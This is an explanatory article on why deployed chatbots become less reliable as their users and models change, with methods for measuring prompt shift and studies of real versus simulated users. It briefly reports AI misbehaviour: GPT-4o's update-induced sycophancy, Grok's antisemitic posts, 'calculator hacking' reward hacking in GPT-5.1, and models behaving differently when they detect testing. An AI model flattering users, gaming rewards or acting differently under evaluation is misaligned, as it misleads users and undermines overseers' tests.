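# Keeping a chatbot reliable when its users and its model change

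## Why a tested chatbot can start to fail

Today's chatbots answer people in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers test a chatbot before they release it, but the results apply only to the version tested and the kinds of conversation the test included. After release, people use the chatbot for purposes the developers did not anticipate, and the developers revise the model or other parts of the system. The chatbot can then start to fail more often, or in ways the tests did not cover.

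A failure is any reply that the developers themselves would call bad, such as a false statement, flattery, or an answer to a question the user did not ask. A language model can give different replies to the same message, so a chatbot may fail only some of the time. One passed test is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable, even before anything has changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, shows the effect on repeat users: a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

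### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The language model that writes a chatbot's replies, called the response model, is only one part of the chatbot. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same until the developers replace them. In every conversation, the model also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the chatbot's operator. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Many chatbots keep a memory of what a user said in earlier conversations, and many can use tools such as web search or a customer database. Ordinary software assembles the model's input, runs the model on servers and passes on its output. A change in any of these parts can change the replies, and "model update" here means any such change, whether or not the weights are new.

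A tested chatbot can start to fail when its model's weights change. In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI has also seen memory make such flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

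A change to the system prompt can do as much damage, even if the weights stay the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and said the language model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the Grok team as saying the fault began with an update to "upstream" code on the night of 7 July. Both accounts could be true if the update put the old instruction back into the prompt, but both rely on xAI's own statements.

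Tools add a source of change that developers do not control. The software blogger Willison (2025) quoted xAI on one such fault in Grok 4. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web because it has none, and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The spread of the meme was enough to make the reply go wrong, even if xAI changed nothing.

A chatbot's settings and serving software can also make it fail, and these causes are less visible. In spring 2026, users complained of worse replies from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lowered default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded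 Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that engineers at Nubank, a digital bank that runs customer-service agents on language models, caught a fault of this kind before it reached customers. By simulating conversations, they found a serving configuration that lacked the tool-call parser, the code that turns the model's text into a request to a tool.

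### Two movements

The user population can change as well as the system. This population is the people who use the chatbot in a given period, with the purposes they bring. When it changes, so does the prompt distribution, which is how often each kind of message occurs. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and that people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Such a change can happen without new users if existing users find new purposes for the chatbot.

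A distribution shift is a difference between the conversations a system was built or tested on and those it now receives. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) study one form of it, the difference between the prompts a model receives after release and those used in its instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. They tuned small open models on real prompts from one period, user group or region, then compared each with a model tuned on prompts from the same period, group or region as the test questions. The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This does not mean that quality fell by 73%, because a model can lose most comparisons by small margins. The models were also small and specialised, and a change of audience probably affects such models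 more than a large general chatbot. The result is still good evidence that prompts from different populations differ enough to affect performance.

Changes in how people use a chatbot may affect its behaviour more than a change of model does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases of ChatGPT's GPT‑5 series. They found that a rate often varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. They caution that the system prompt was also revised during these periods, so the variation can't all be attributed to users.

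Changes in the model can also change how people use the chatbot. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to the replies they get. A chatbot that gets better at medical questions may well receive more of them, and harder ones.

### What developers measure, and on whom

An offline evaluation tests a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts before release. Developers mark each reply by hand, with code, or with a grader, which is a language model instructed to look for a defined kind of failure. The method is fast and repeatable, and it doesn't harm users. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and developers compare the results. Anthropic notes that this takes days or weeks and requires enough users, and that the results often give little idea of why the numbers differ. Developers can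 also study production traffic, the real conversations people have with the released system. This traffic comes from the chatbot's actual users, but developers can find a failure there only after someone has received the bad reply.

Each method gives a failure rate for some population under some version of the chatbot. The overall rate is a weighted sum. Divide the users into groups, and for each group g write s(g) for its share of all users and f(g) for the fraction of its conversations that fail under the current model. Then

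F = Σ s(g) × f(g).

(If some groups talk to the chatbot far more than others, s(g) should be the group's share of conversations.)

Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time for group A, which makes up 95% of its users, and 6% of the time for group B, which makes up the other 5%. Its overall failure rate is 0.95% + 0.30% = 1.25%. The developers prepare an update that lowers the failure rate for A to 0.8% but raises it for B to 8%. Meanwhile, B grows to 20% of users. An offline evaluation that still uses the old mix of users puts the new model's failure rate at 0.76% + 0.40% = 1.16%, which is lower than before, so the developers release the update. The failure rate among actual users is then 0.64% + 1.60% = 2.24%.

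| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix of users (5% in group B) | 1.25% | 1.16% | −0.09 points |
| New mix of users (20% in group B) | 2.00% | 2.24% | +0.24 points |

The rise from 1.25% to 2.24% is 0.99 percentage points, and it splits into three parts:

- Users: +0.75 points. This is what the new mix would have done to the old model, 2.00 − 1.25.
- Model: −0.09 points. This is what the update would have done with the old mix, 1.16 − 1.25.
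- Interaction: +0.33 points. This is the remainder, and it exists because the update changed the failure rates of precisely those groups whose shares were changing. In symbols it is the sum over groups of the change in share times the change in failure rate. Group B supplies 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 points of it, and group A, which shrank while its replies improved, the other 0.03.

Checking the new users and the new model separately misses the interaction between the two changes. A team would find the 0.75-point change when it studied its new users with the old model, and a small improvement when it studied its new model with the old users. Adding the two findings gives a forecast of 1.91%, which is a third of a point too low.

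The table also shows why valid measurements of the same update can give different results. In the offline evaluation, the new model is better by 0.09 points. In an A/B test run after B has grown, it is worse by 0.24 points, because both versions then serve the new mix of users. A comparison of production traffic before and after the release shows a deterioration of 0.99 points, most of which would have happened without the update. The update lowers the overall rate while B makes up less than one in eleven users, and raises it above that share.

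The formula is only reliable if users are grouped correctly. If the people in group A take up a new and harder task, A's failure rate rises with no change in any group's share, and the formula counts the rise as a change in the model. The formula also gives every failure equal weight, though people would seldom consider all failures equally serious. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant at a workshop on monitoring AI systems, held by the US standards agency NIST, who said it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children, doctors or office workers.

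### Why the tests fall behind

A test set is a sample of one population at one time. Suppose the developers in the example had drawn 1,000 prompts from their traffic before group B grew. The sample would have been fair at the time, and about 50 of the prompts would have come from B. The old model would fail on 3 of those and the new one on 4, so B's worse treatment would appear as only one extra failure, well within the variation from one run to the next.

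Most test sets are less representative than that. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures in bug reports and support requests, which is sensible for a team that has no tests. But these tasks reflect past users and the model they complained about. Once a chatbot handles nearly all of them, they become a regression suite, which tests whether it can still do what it used to do. Anthropic also warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage. Williams and colleagues find the same weakness in the industry's safety tests, which lean towards prompts chosen because they are difficult or adversarial. Such prompts help to find out how severe failures can be, but are poor for estimating how often they will happen. Williams and colleagues add that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

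Better sampling would fix much of this for failures that already have a definition. If flattery is on the list, a grader can count it in any conversation from any user, and an increase will show up in the count. But better sampling doesn't help with an unknown failure type, a recurring kind of bad reply that nobody has yet defined. The measured failure rate is a sum over the kinds of failure on the list, so a missing kind adds nothing to it, however common it becomes. In the fictitious example, the 2.24% includes only failures that somebody had thought to look for, and the true rate could be higher by an unknown amount.

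*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) identifies both new user behaviour and updates to the response model as sources of new error types. "Calculator hacking", which Williams and colleagues describe as a new form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward), appeared with GPT‑5.1. A failure can also be already known but missing from the release tests, as sycophancy was at OpenAI before April 2025.

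Asking a grader simply whether anything is wrong with a reply may not catch the errors that a more specific list leaves out. Petrak and colleagues report that language models have trouble identifying errors that their instructions do not describe. For this reason, the researchers treat discovering new kinds of errors as a separate problem. User complaints can reveal errors nobody anticipated, but few users send them, and fewer explain what went wrong.

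Keeping a chatbot reliable starts with its users. A team measures how they and their prompts have changed, tests the chatbot on its new users, and compares the new version with the old one on the same prompts. It can then replay recent conversations through the new version to forecast failures before deciding whether to release it. After the release, the team monitors live conversations for changes in the rates of known failures and searches them for failures that nobody has defined. The team traces each failure it finds to a cause and repairs it. Because the repair is another model update, it needs testing too.

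## Measuring how users and their prompts have changed

The simplest way to find out whether users have changed is to compare random samples of conversations from two periods. For each sample, a team works out the share of conversations on each topic, in each language and from people new to the chatbot, as well as the usual length of a message and the number of turns in a conversation (its depth). Any of these measures can change while the others stay the same. For example, if people who used to ask one question start to hold long conversations about the same subjects, a count of topics won't show the change.

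Length, depth and the share of new users can be measured directly from the logs. Topics need a classifier, usually a language model that assigns each conversation to a category, and the comparison is fair only if the same classifier labels both samples. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), one of a series on how people use Claude, introduced a new classifier and a higher sampling rate. A team that changes its classifier should also run the new one on its old conversations, because otherwise it may mistake the effect of the new classifier for a change in its users.

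The team also has to choose between counting people and counting messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users aged 18 to 25 send 46% of messages. This doesn't mean they make up 46% of users, because someone who sends 500 messages a week counts 500 times in a share of messages and only once in a share of users.

### What usage studies have found

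When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 80% of its users had typically masculine first names. By June 2025, more than half of its weekly users had typically feminine ones, according to Quartz's report on *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI economists and a Harvard economist. The study also found that ChatGPT use grew faster in lower-income countries. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the main topics were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), and people were turning to ChatGPT more for personal matters and less for work.

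These changes have continued in 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that usage grew across age groups and in more countries, and that the share from people with typically feminine names rose further. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. All these figures exclude business and education accounts, and a first name is only a rough guide to gender.

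Overall shares can hide changes within groups. If ChatGPT grows fastest in countries with young users, its overall audience may get younger even as the audience in every country gets older. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* avoids this problem by comparing the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in each of 111 countries with that country's average for the second quarter of 2025. A company with several products or markets could likewise compare each one with its own earlier average.

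Claude's users have also spread out over more tasks. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of use on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while questions about sport, home maintenance and which product to buy became more common. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also finds that experienced users are more likely to get a successful reply. NeuronFeed puts the difference at 10% for people with at least six months' use. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that the gap remains after controls for task, model, country and use case. Selection may still explain part of it, since people whom Claude serves badly probably stop using it. Whatever the cause, an influx of new users can lower a chatbot's success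 rate when nothing else has changed, so the share of new users is worth tracking separately.

The counts in these studies can show that conversations have changed but not why, because none of the studies separates changes in the users from changes in the product. In an earlier edition of its index, Anthropic noted that usage had changed over eight months in which its models improved, it added features, and its consumer base broadened.

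### Comparing text without labels

Counts also depend on categories that somebody chose in advance, so a purpose that nobody foresaw will end up under "other" or in a category that doesn't fit. Several measures therefore compare the text of two samples directly. Most start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists.

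Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed a score for the gap between machine-written and human-written text. Seegmiller and Preum, whose study of prompt shift the previous section introduced, use it on two samples of prompts instead. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every prompt from both periods.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into k clusters of similar prompts.
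3. For each period, work out the share of prompts in each cluster. Call the old shares P and the new shares Q.
4. Mix the two periods in some proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far each period lies from the mixture. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over clusters, and likewise for Q. A direct comparison of P with Q would be infinite whenever a cluster had prompts from P and none from Q, and the mixture avoids this.
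5. Convert each divergence to a number between 0 and 1 by taking exp(−c × KL), where c is usually 5. Plot the resulting pair of numbers for every λ between 0 and 1, and take the area under the curve.

MAUVE is 1 if the two periods have identical cluster shares and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. If groups A and B from the earlier example never share a cluster and neither changes its prompts, MAUVE is about 0.96 when B grows from 5% to 20% of conversations. That is close to the value for no change, even though the same growth raised the old model's failure rate from 1.25% to 2.00%. A measure of overall similarity can therefore change very little when a small group with a high failure rate grows enough to make the chatbot much less reliable.

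A *MAUVE* score means little without a comparison. In the software's documentation, the developers advise using the score only to compare results with identical settings, because changing c changes the score. They recommend at least a few thousand texts on each side and warn that smaller samples raise the score. Pillutla and colleagues found that the ranking of text generators hardly changed when they varied k from 100 to 5,000. The score is less stable than the ranking. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) found that the score still depended on the number of samples after 5,000 texts, with the software's usual setting of one cluster for every ten texts.

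The embedding matters at least as much, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) shows by trying several. Mean pooling, a common choice, averages the model's internal numbers over all the words in a text. Kornhardt and colleagues inserted meaningless marker tokens into texts and found that MAUVE with mean pooling was close to zero at 10% contamination. Beyond that, it could not separate moderate from severe damage. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports the opposite problem for some changes, finding that the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several changes on the surface of the text.

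The delta-score asks how typical the new prompts would have been in the old period. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a text x in a collection P as

D(x, P) = 2 − (average cosine distance from x to the texts in P).

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so a text near the middle of the collection has a high depth and an oddity has a low one. Draw one old prompt X and one new prompt Y at random. The delta-score is the probability that the old one is no deeper than the new one:

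Δ(P, Q) = Pr[D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P)].

A score of 0.5 means that new prompts are as typical of the old period as the old prompts were, and a lower score means that they are less typical. Swapping the two periods can change the score.

The delta-score can miss a change in what users ask about. With cosine distance, a prompt's depth depends only on its angle to one central direction, which is the average of the old embeddings after each is scaled to the same length. Suppose half the old prompts are about cooking and half about tax, and the two topics lie at equal angles on opposite sides of that direction. If everybody stops asking about cooking, the delta-score stays at about 0.5, while MAUVE, with one cluster for each topic, would fall below 0.3.

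The delta-score needs fewer texts. In the 2023 paper, 500 texts from each side gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.009. The paper also includes a significance test, but it gives the variance expected by chance as 1/m + 1/n for samples of m and n texts, which is twelve times the usual formula for a rank-sum test. With 1,000 prompts on each side, the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.045, and the usual one gives 0.013. The smaller figure is much closer to the 0.01 that Seegmiller and Preum later observed between random samples. A team that used the larger one would overlook real changes.

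Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of each token (a word or part of a word) was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. To measure shift, Seegmiller and Preum train a model on the old prompts and compute its perplexity on the new ones. This can miss a shift because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of other text, so it may predict new prompts well even if no earlier user wrote anything like them.

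BLEU, developed to score machine translation, counts how many runs of one to four words in one sample of prompts also occur in the other. It detects copied phrases and changes of vocabulary well. However, it gives a low score to prompts that ask the same thing in different words, and a single popular template can make two samples look alike.

### The LENS study

LENS, a framework from Seegmiller and Preum (2026), is the fullest attempt to connect such measures with a model's performance. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered them by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Each record includes the time, the state and country, and a scrambled (hashed) version of the user's internet address. The conversations date from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 (*Invisible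 failures in human-AI interactions*, 2026), and most involve GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. They are therefore more than two years old, and they come from people who went looking for a free way to use these models.

Seegmiller and Preum keep about 479,000 conversations labelled as English and use only the first message and the first reply, so changes in conversation depth lie outside the study. They then construct 192 settings in which the training prompts differ from the test prompts:

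- **Time (64 settings).** They divide the data into 12 equal parts, which they call months, train on everything up to one month and test on a later one.
- **User group (56 settings).** They form eight groups by how early an internet address first appeared and how many prompts a day it sent, then train on one group and test on another.
- **Place (72 settings).** They train on one of nine cities, states or regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and test on another.

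These settings use 27 different training sets, each with 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models (Llama3‑8B, Qwen2.5‑7B and Qwen2.5‑14B) on each set to imitate the replies in WildChat, producing 81 models. In every setting, they compared the trained model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the test period, group or place. Both answered 100 test prompts, and GPT‑4o judged which reply was better or declared a tie.

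The averages below cover all three base models. Wins and losses are those of the model with the mismatched training.

| | MAUVE | Delta-score | BLEU | Loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

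The first half of the table is convincing evidence that real prompts change. MAUVE between random samples was 0.96 with little variation, and it was well below that in all three kinds of setting. The other measures are less consistent. The delta-score for change over time was 0.42 and 0.40 with embeddings from the two Qwen models, but 0.50, which means no change, with Llama's. Perplexity barely separated the real changes from the random samples. The published perplexities average between 0.0075 and 0.0186, but the paper's formula cannot give a value below 1, so they must be on some other scale.

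The very low MAUVE score between places should be read with caution. Seegmiller and Preum use only 1,000 prompts from each side, fewer than MAUVE's developers recommend. They also use mean pooling, and Kornhardt and colleagues saw the score collapse after slight contamination when they used that method. A score of 0.05 is good evidence that the prompts differ, but not that they have almost nothing in common. Language may account for some of the difference, since one of the Paris prompts in the paper is in French, although the data should contain only English.

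#### What the losses mean

The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average, but that figure doesn't represent the results for time, groups or places. The loss rate is 44% for time and almost twice that for groups and places.

Even the separate rates need a baseline, because two equally good models also lose to each other. In the time settings, the model with older data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. If the decided comparisons had split evenly, each side would have won about 41%. The measured disadvantage of old training data is therefore a small but believable 3 or 4 points. It tended to grow with the gap in time. For example, Qwen2.5‑7B lost 53% and won 30% when trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7.

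The study has no such baseline for its loss rates. Seegmiller and Preum measured text similarity between random samples, but they report no contest between two models trained on random samples. The contests show how much better a model would do if its developers had trained it on the right prompts, but not whether an existing chatbot handles new prompts worse than it handled old ones.

The amount of shift does not explain the losses. User groups differ less than time periods by MAUVE, the delta-score and BLEU, yet their loss rate is twice as high. The clearest single case is the model trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's. MAUVE between the two was 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the model lost 77% of its comparisons, compared with an average of 44% over time. Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as frequently correlated between groups and places, but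 the losses hardly vary between user groups. MAUVE varied by about 0.19 between pairs of groups, while the reported loss rates varied by 2 to 4 points, depending on the base model. With 100 prompts in each setting, chance alone would make a true loss rate of 88% vary by about 3 points (one standard deviation).

The experiment's design explains part of the difference between the results for time and those for groups and places. The oracle for a later month was trained on all the data up to that month, including the data used to train the model it was compared with. In the example above, about half of the oracle's training prompts would have come from months 0 to 3. With that much overlap, near-equal results are to be expected. The models for groups and places were trained on separate data, which should make the comparisons more one-sided. But it is hard to see why that would leave the mismatched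 model with only 1% or 2% of the wins, when both models had the same base and the same kind of teacher.

Repeated prompts may have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum compared 90 pairs of prompts by hand, choosing old prompts that were typical and new ones that were unusual. They found that heavy users often sent variations of one template, such as a request for a very short reply to post in a discussion. Some later prompts also followed templates, including one that asks for instructions for the image generator Midjourney. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of these Midjourney requests in WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum made sure that no prompt was in both the oracle's training data and the test, but they do not report doing the same for users, so an oracle could have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

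The examples from particular places also suggest that a few busy users may account for much of what looks like a regional difference. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts in the appendix ask for scripts about American college sport, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. The paper specifies unique prompts, but it gives the same total of 479,000 before and after that step, so removing duplicates can't have changed much. Templates can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because they should raise the losses much more in some groups than in others.

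The user groups are also inexact, because an internet address does not always correspond to one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts 1.8 million hashed addresses for 2.5 million conversations in a larger release of WildChat, and treats results about individual users with caution. Someone who returns from a new address will appear in LENS as a late adopter.

The judge is another possible source of error. Language models that compare two replies can favour the one in a particular position, and the usual safeguard is to judge every pair in both orders. Seegmiller and Preum instruct GPT‑4o to ignore the order but don't report reversing it. After its first commit, their public repository, *pkseeg/lens*, contained only a note that the code was still to come, so it couldn't be used to check. If the order was the same throughout, a preference for one position would also have distorted the time results,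 but those are nearly balanced, so position alone probably can't account for losses of 88%.

The base models have only 7 to 14 billion weights and learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 prompts. Doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion did not reduce the losses, but that is a narrow range, and the study includes no frontier model trained on a wide variety of instructions. For a company that trains a small model on its own customers' questions, LENS is a good reason to expect trouble when the customers change. How much trouble will remain uncertain until somebody repeats the contests with random samples, different users for training and testing, and the order of the replies reversed.

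### Choosing measures for 1,000 prompts from each period

A team with 1,000 prompts from each period should start with the counts by category, because they detect change better than the general measures when there is a category for what changed. If group B can be identified by account data or topic, its growth from 5% to 20% is about ten times the standard error of the difference. Even a rise from 5% to 7.5% would be hard to attribute to chance. For message length, the median and the longest tenth are more useful than the average, which a few pasted documents can distort. Measuring conversation depth requires full conversations, not just first messages.

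The team should draw two samples each time, one at random from all conversations and one with at most one conversation per user. The first represents the chatbot's workload and the second its users. If a change shows up only in the first, a few busy users or an automated script may have caused it. The team can check further by grouping prompts that differ only in the words filled into a template.

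MAUVE is the best of the four measures for changes without a label, provided the team creates its own baseline. The team should embed both samples with one fixed model and form the clusters once from all 2,000 prompts. The software's rule would give 100 clusters, each with about ten prompts from each period, so using 30 to 50 clusters would probably give steadier estimates of each cluster's share. The team then shuffles the "old" and "new" labels a thousand times, recalculating the score each time, which is quick because the clusters stay the same. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are as low as the real one, the prompts have probably changed. This test works best on the sample with one conversation per user, since shuffling treats the prompts as independent.

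The delta-score is a useful addition mainly because it gives every new prompt a depth, which measures how typical the prompt is of the old period, so the team can read the 50 least typical ones. BLEU is worth running if the team suspects copied prompts. Perplexity adds little unless the team already has a model trained on its old prompts. Whatever the scores, somebody should read about 20 prompts from each of the clusters whose share has grown most, because an old test set is most likely to lack prompts like these.

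## Testing the chatbot on the people who now use it

Once a team knows which groups of users have arrived or grown, it needs to test how well the chatbot serves them. New test prompts on the right subjects are not enough, because the people who write them usually include the facts that matter and ask for what they want. Real users may leave out a crucial detail, ask about something other than what they want to know, or misread a correct reply, and some groups do so more than others.

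### Medical advice for the public

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from the University of Oxford that measures a model's medical knowledge separately from how much it helps its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case might involve.

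Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers assigned them at random to GPT‑4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

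| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

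The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, and fewer than 35% of participants then put one in their answer. So in about a third of cases, the model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. About 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, only slightly more than the 34% of those the models mentioned.

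A small omission could change the advice completely. Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT‑4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as an example of inconsistency. Whether the cause was the omission or inconsistency, a test that supplied the complete scenario would have missed the problem.

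Exam questions didn't predict participants' results any better. The models often scored over 80% on licensing exam questions about a condition, but in some of those cases fewer than 20% of participants using the same model answered correctly.

The participants read about an illness they did not have, and the models date from 2024. Newer models contain more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, suggests that progress on that problem isn't steady. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT‑5.4 asked for much less context than GPT‑5.2, and OpenAI lists this as a weakness when the user may have left something out. Yet its score on the Consensus part of HealthBench rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. A team that looked only at this score would see an improvement, though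 the new model may be worse for people who forget to mention a symptom.

### Simulated users in place of real ones

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. In the Oxford study, this would have given the wrong impression, because the simulated patients did better than people on average and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right response either every time or never.

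The simulated patients' scores also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. If they had been a perfect guide, people would have scored 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. Instead, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing a response, and the same or slightly lower on naming conditions. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on ten scenarios per model, and the researchers tried only one simulator, GPT‑4o. This is good evidence against trusting an unchecked simulator, but another simulator might do better.

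Larger comparisons have produced similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on τ‑Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a chatbot must look up and change information in a database. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people.

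In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks from τ‑Bench, with GPT‑4o as the chatbot throughout. They found signs of politeness in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of real users'. GPT‑4o's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when they replaced the version of Claude Sonnet simulating the user with a later one.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the chatbot alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, who had been vague, had misunderstood or had done only part of the task. Even so, a chatbot that fails whenever customers are vague needs to ask better questions.

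Seshadri and colleagues' conclusion that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks is less secure. On these tasks, the chatbot succeeded 31% of the time with people in the US and never with simulated users. But the researchers had chosen the tasks because all five simulated attempts failed. A chatbot with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so repeating the simulation would probably have produced some successes. This selection can't easily explain the large gap on moderately difficult tasks, where the chatbot succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people.

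Some evidence supports simulation. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked chatbots much as people did on two narrow tasks, maths tutoring and writing documents. This is compatible with the other results, because a ranking can be right even if the simulator inflates every chatbot's score. Simulation is therefore better for comparing chatbots and finding possible failures than for estimating how often a particular group will experience those failures.

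### Gaps between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of real users. In the US, they recruited Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and white speakers of Standard American English. Each group had three age bands of about 40 people, except that the researchers could find only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. Everyone did four tasks with the same chatbot. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded.

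| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The overall figure for the US was 45.2%, which describes neither dialect group well. The 11-point gap between them remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The chatbot more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details in conversations with AAVE speakers (39% of tasks, against 25% for the other group). The researchers recruited only Black speakers of one dialect and white speakers of the other, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from dialect itself.

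The result for older AAVE speakers comes from only 88 conversations. Their 19-point disadvantage relative to Standard American English speakers of the same age is too large to attribute to chance. But the drop from 41.0% to 33.4% between the youngest and oldest AAVE speakers is little more than one standard error, so there is only weak evidence that the gap widens with age.

Among people aged 18 to 34 in other countries, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The study found no statistically significant differences between countries. But all the participants were proficient in English, so the results don't show how the chatbot would serve people who write in another language or struggle with English. The researchers adjusted for education but didn't report success rates by education level.

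An average can almost completely hide a gap of this size. Suppose that 95% of a retailer's conversations succeed at the 50.6% rate and the other 5%, from a smaller group, succeed at 33.4%. The average is then

0.95 × 50.6% + 0.05 × 33.4% = 49.7%.

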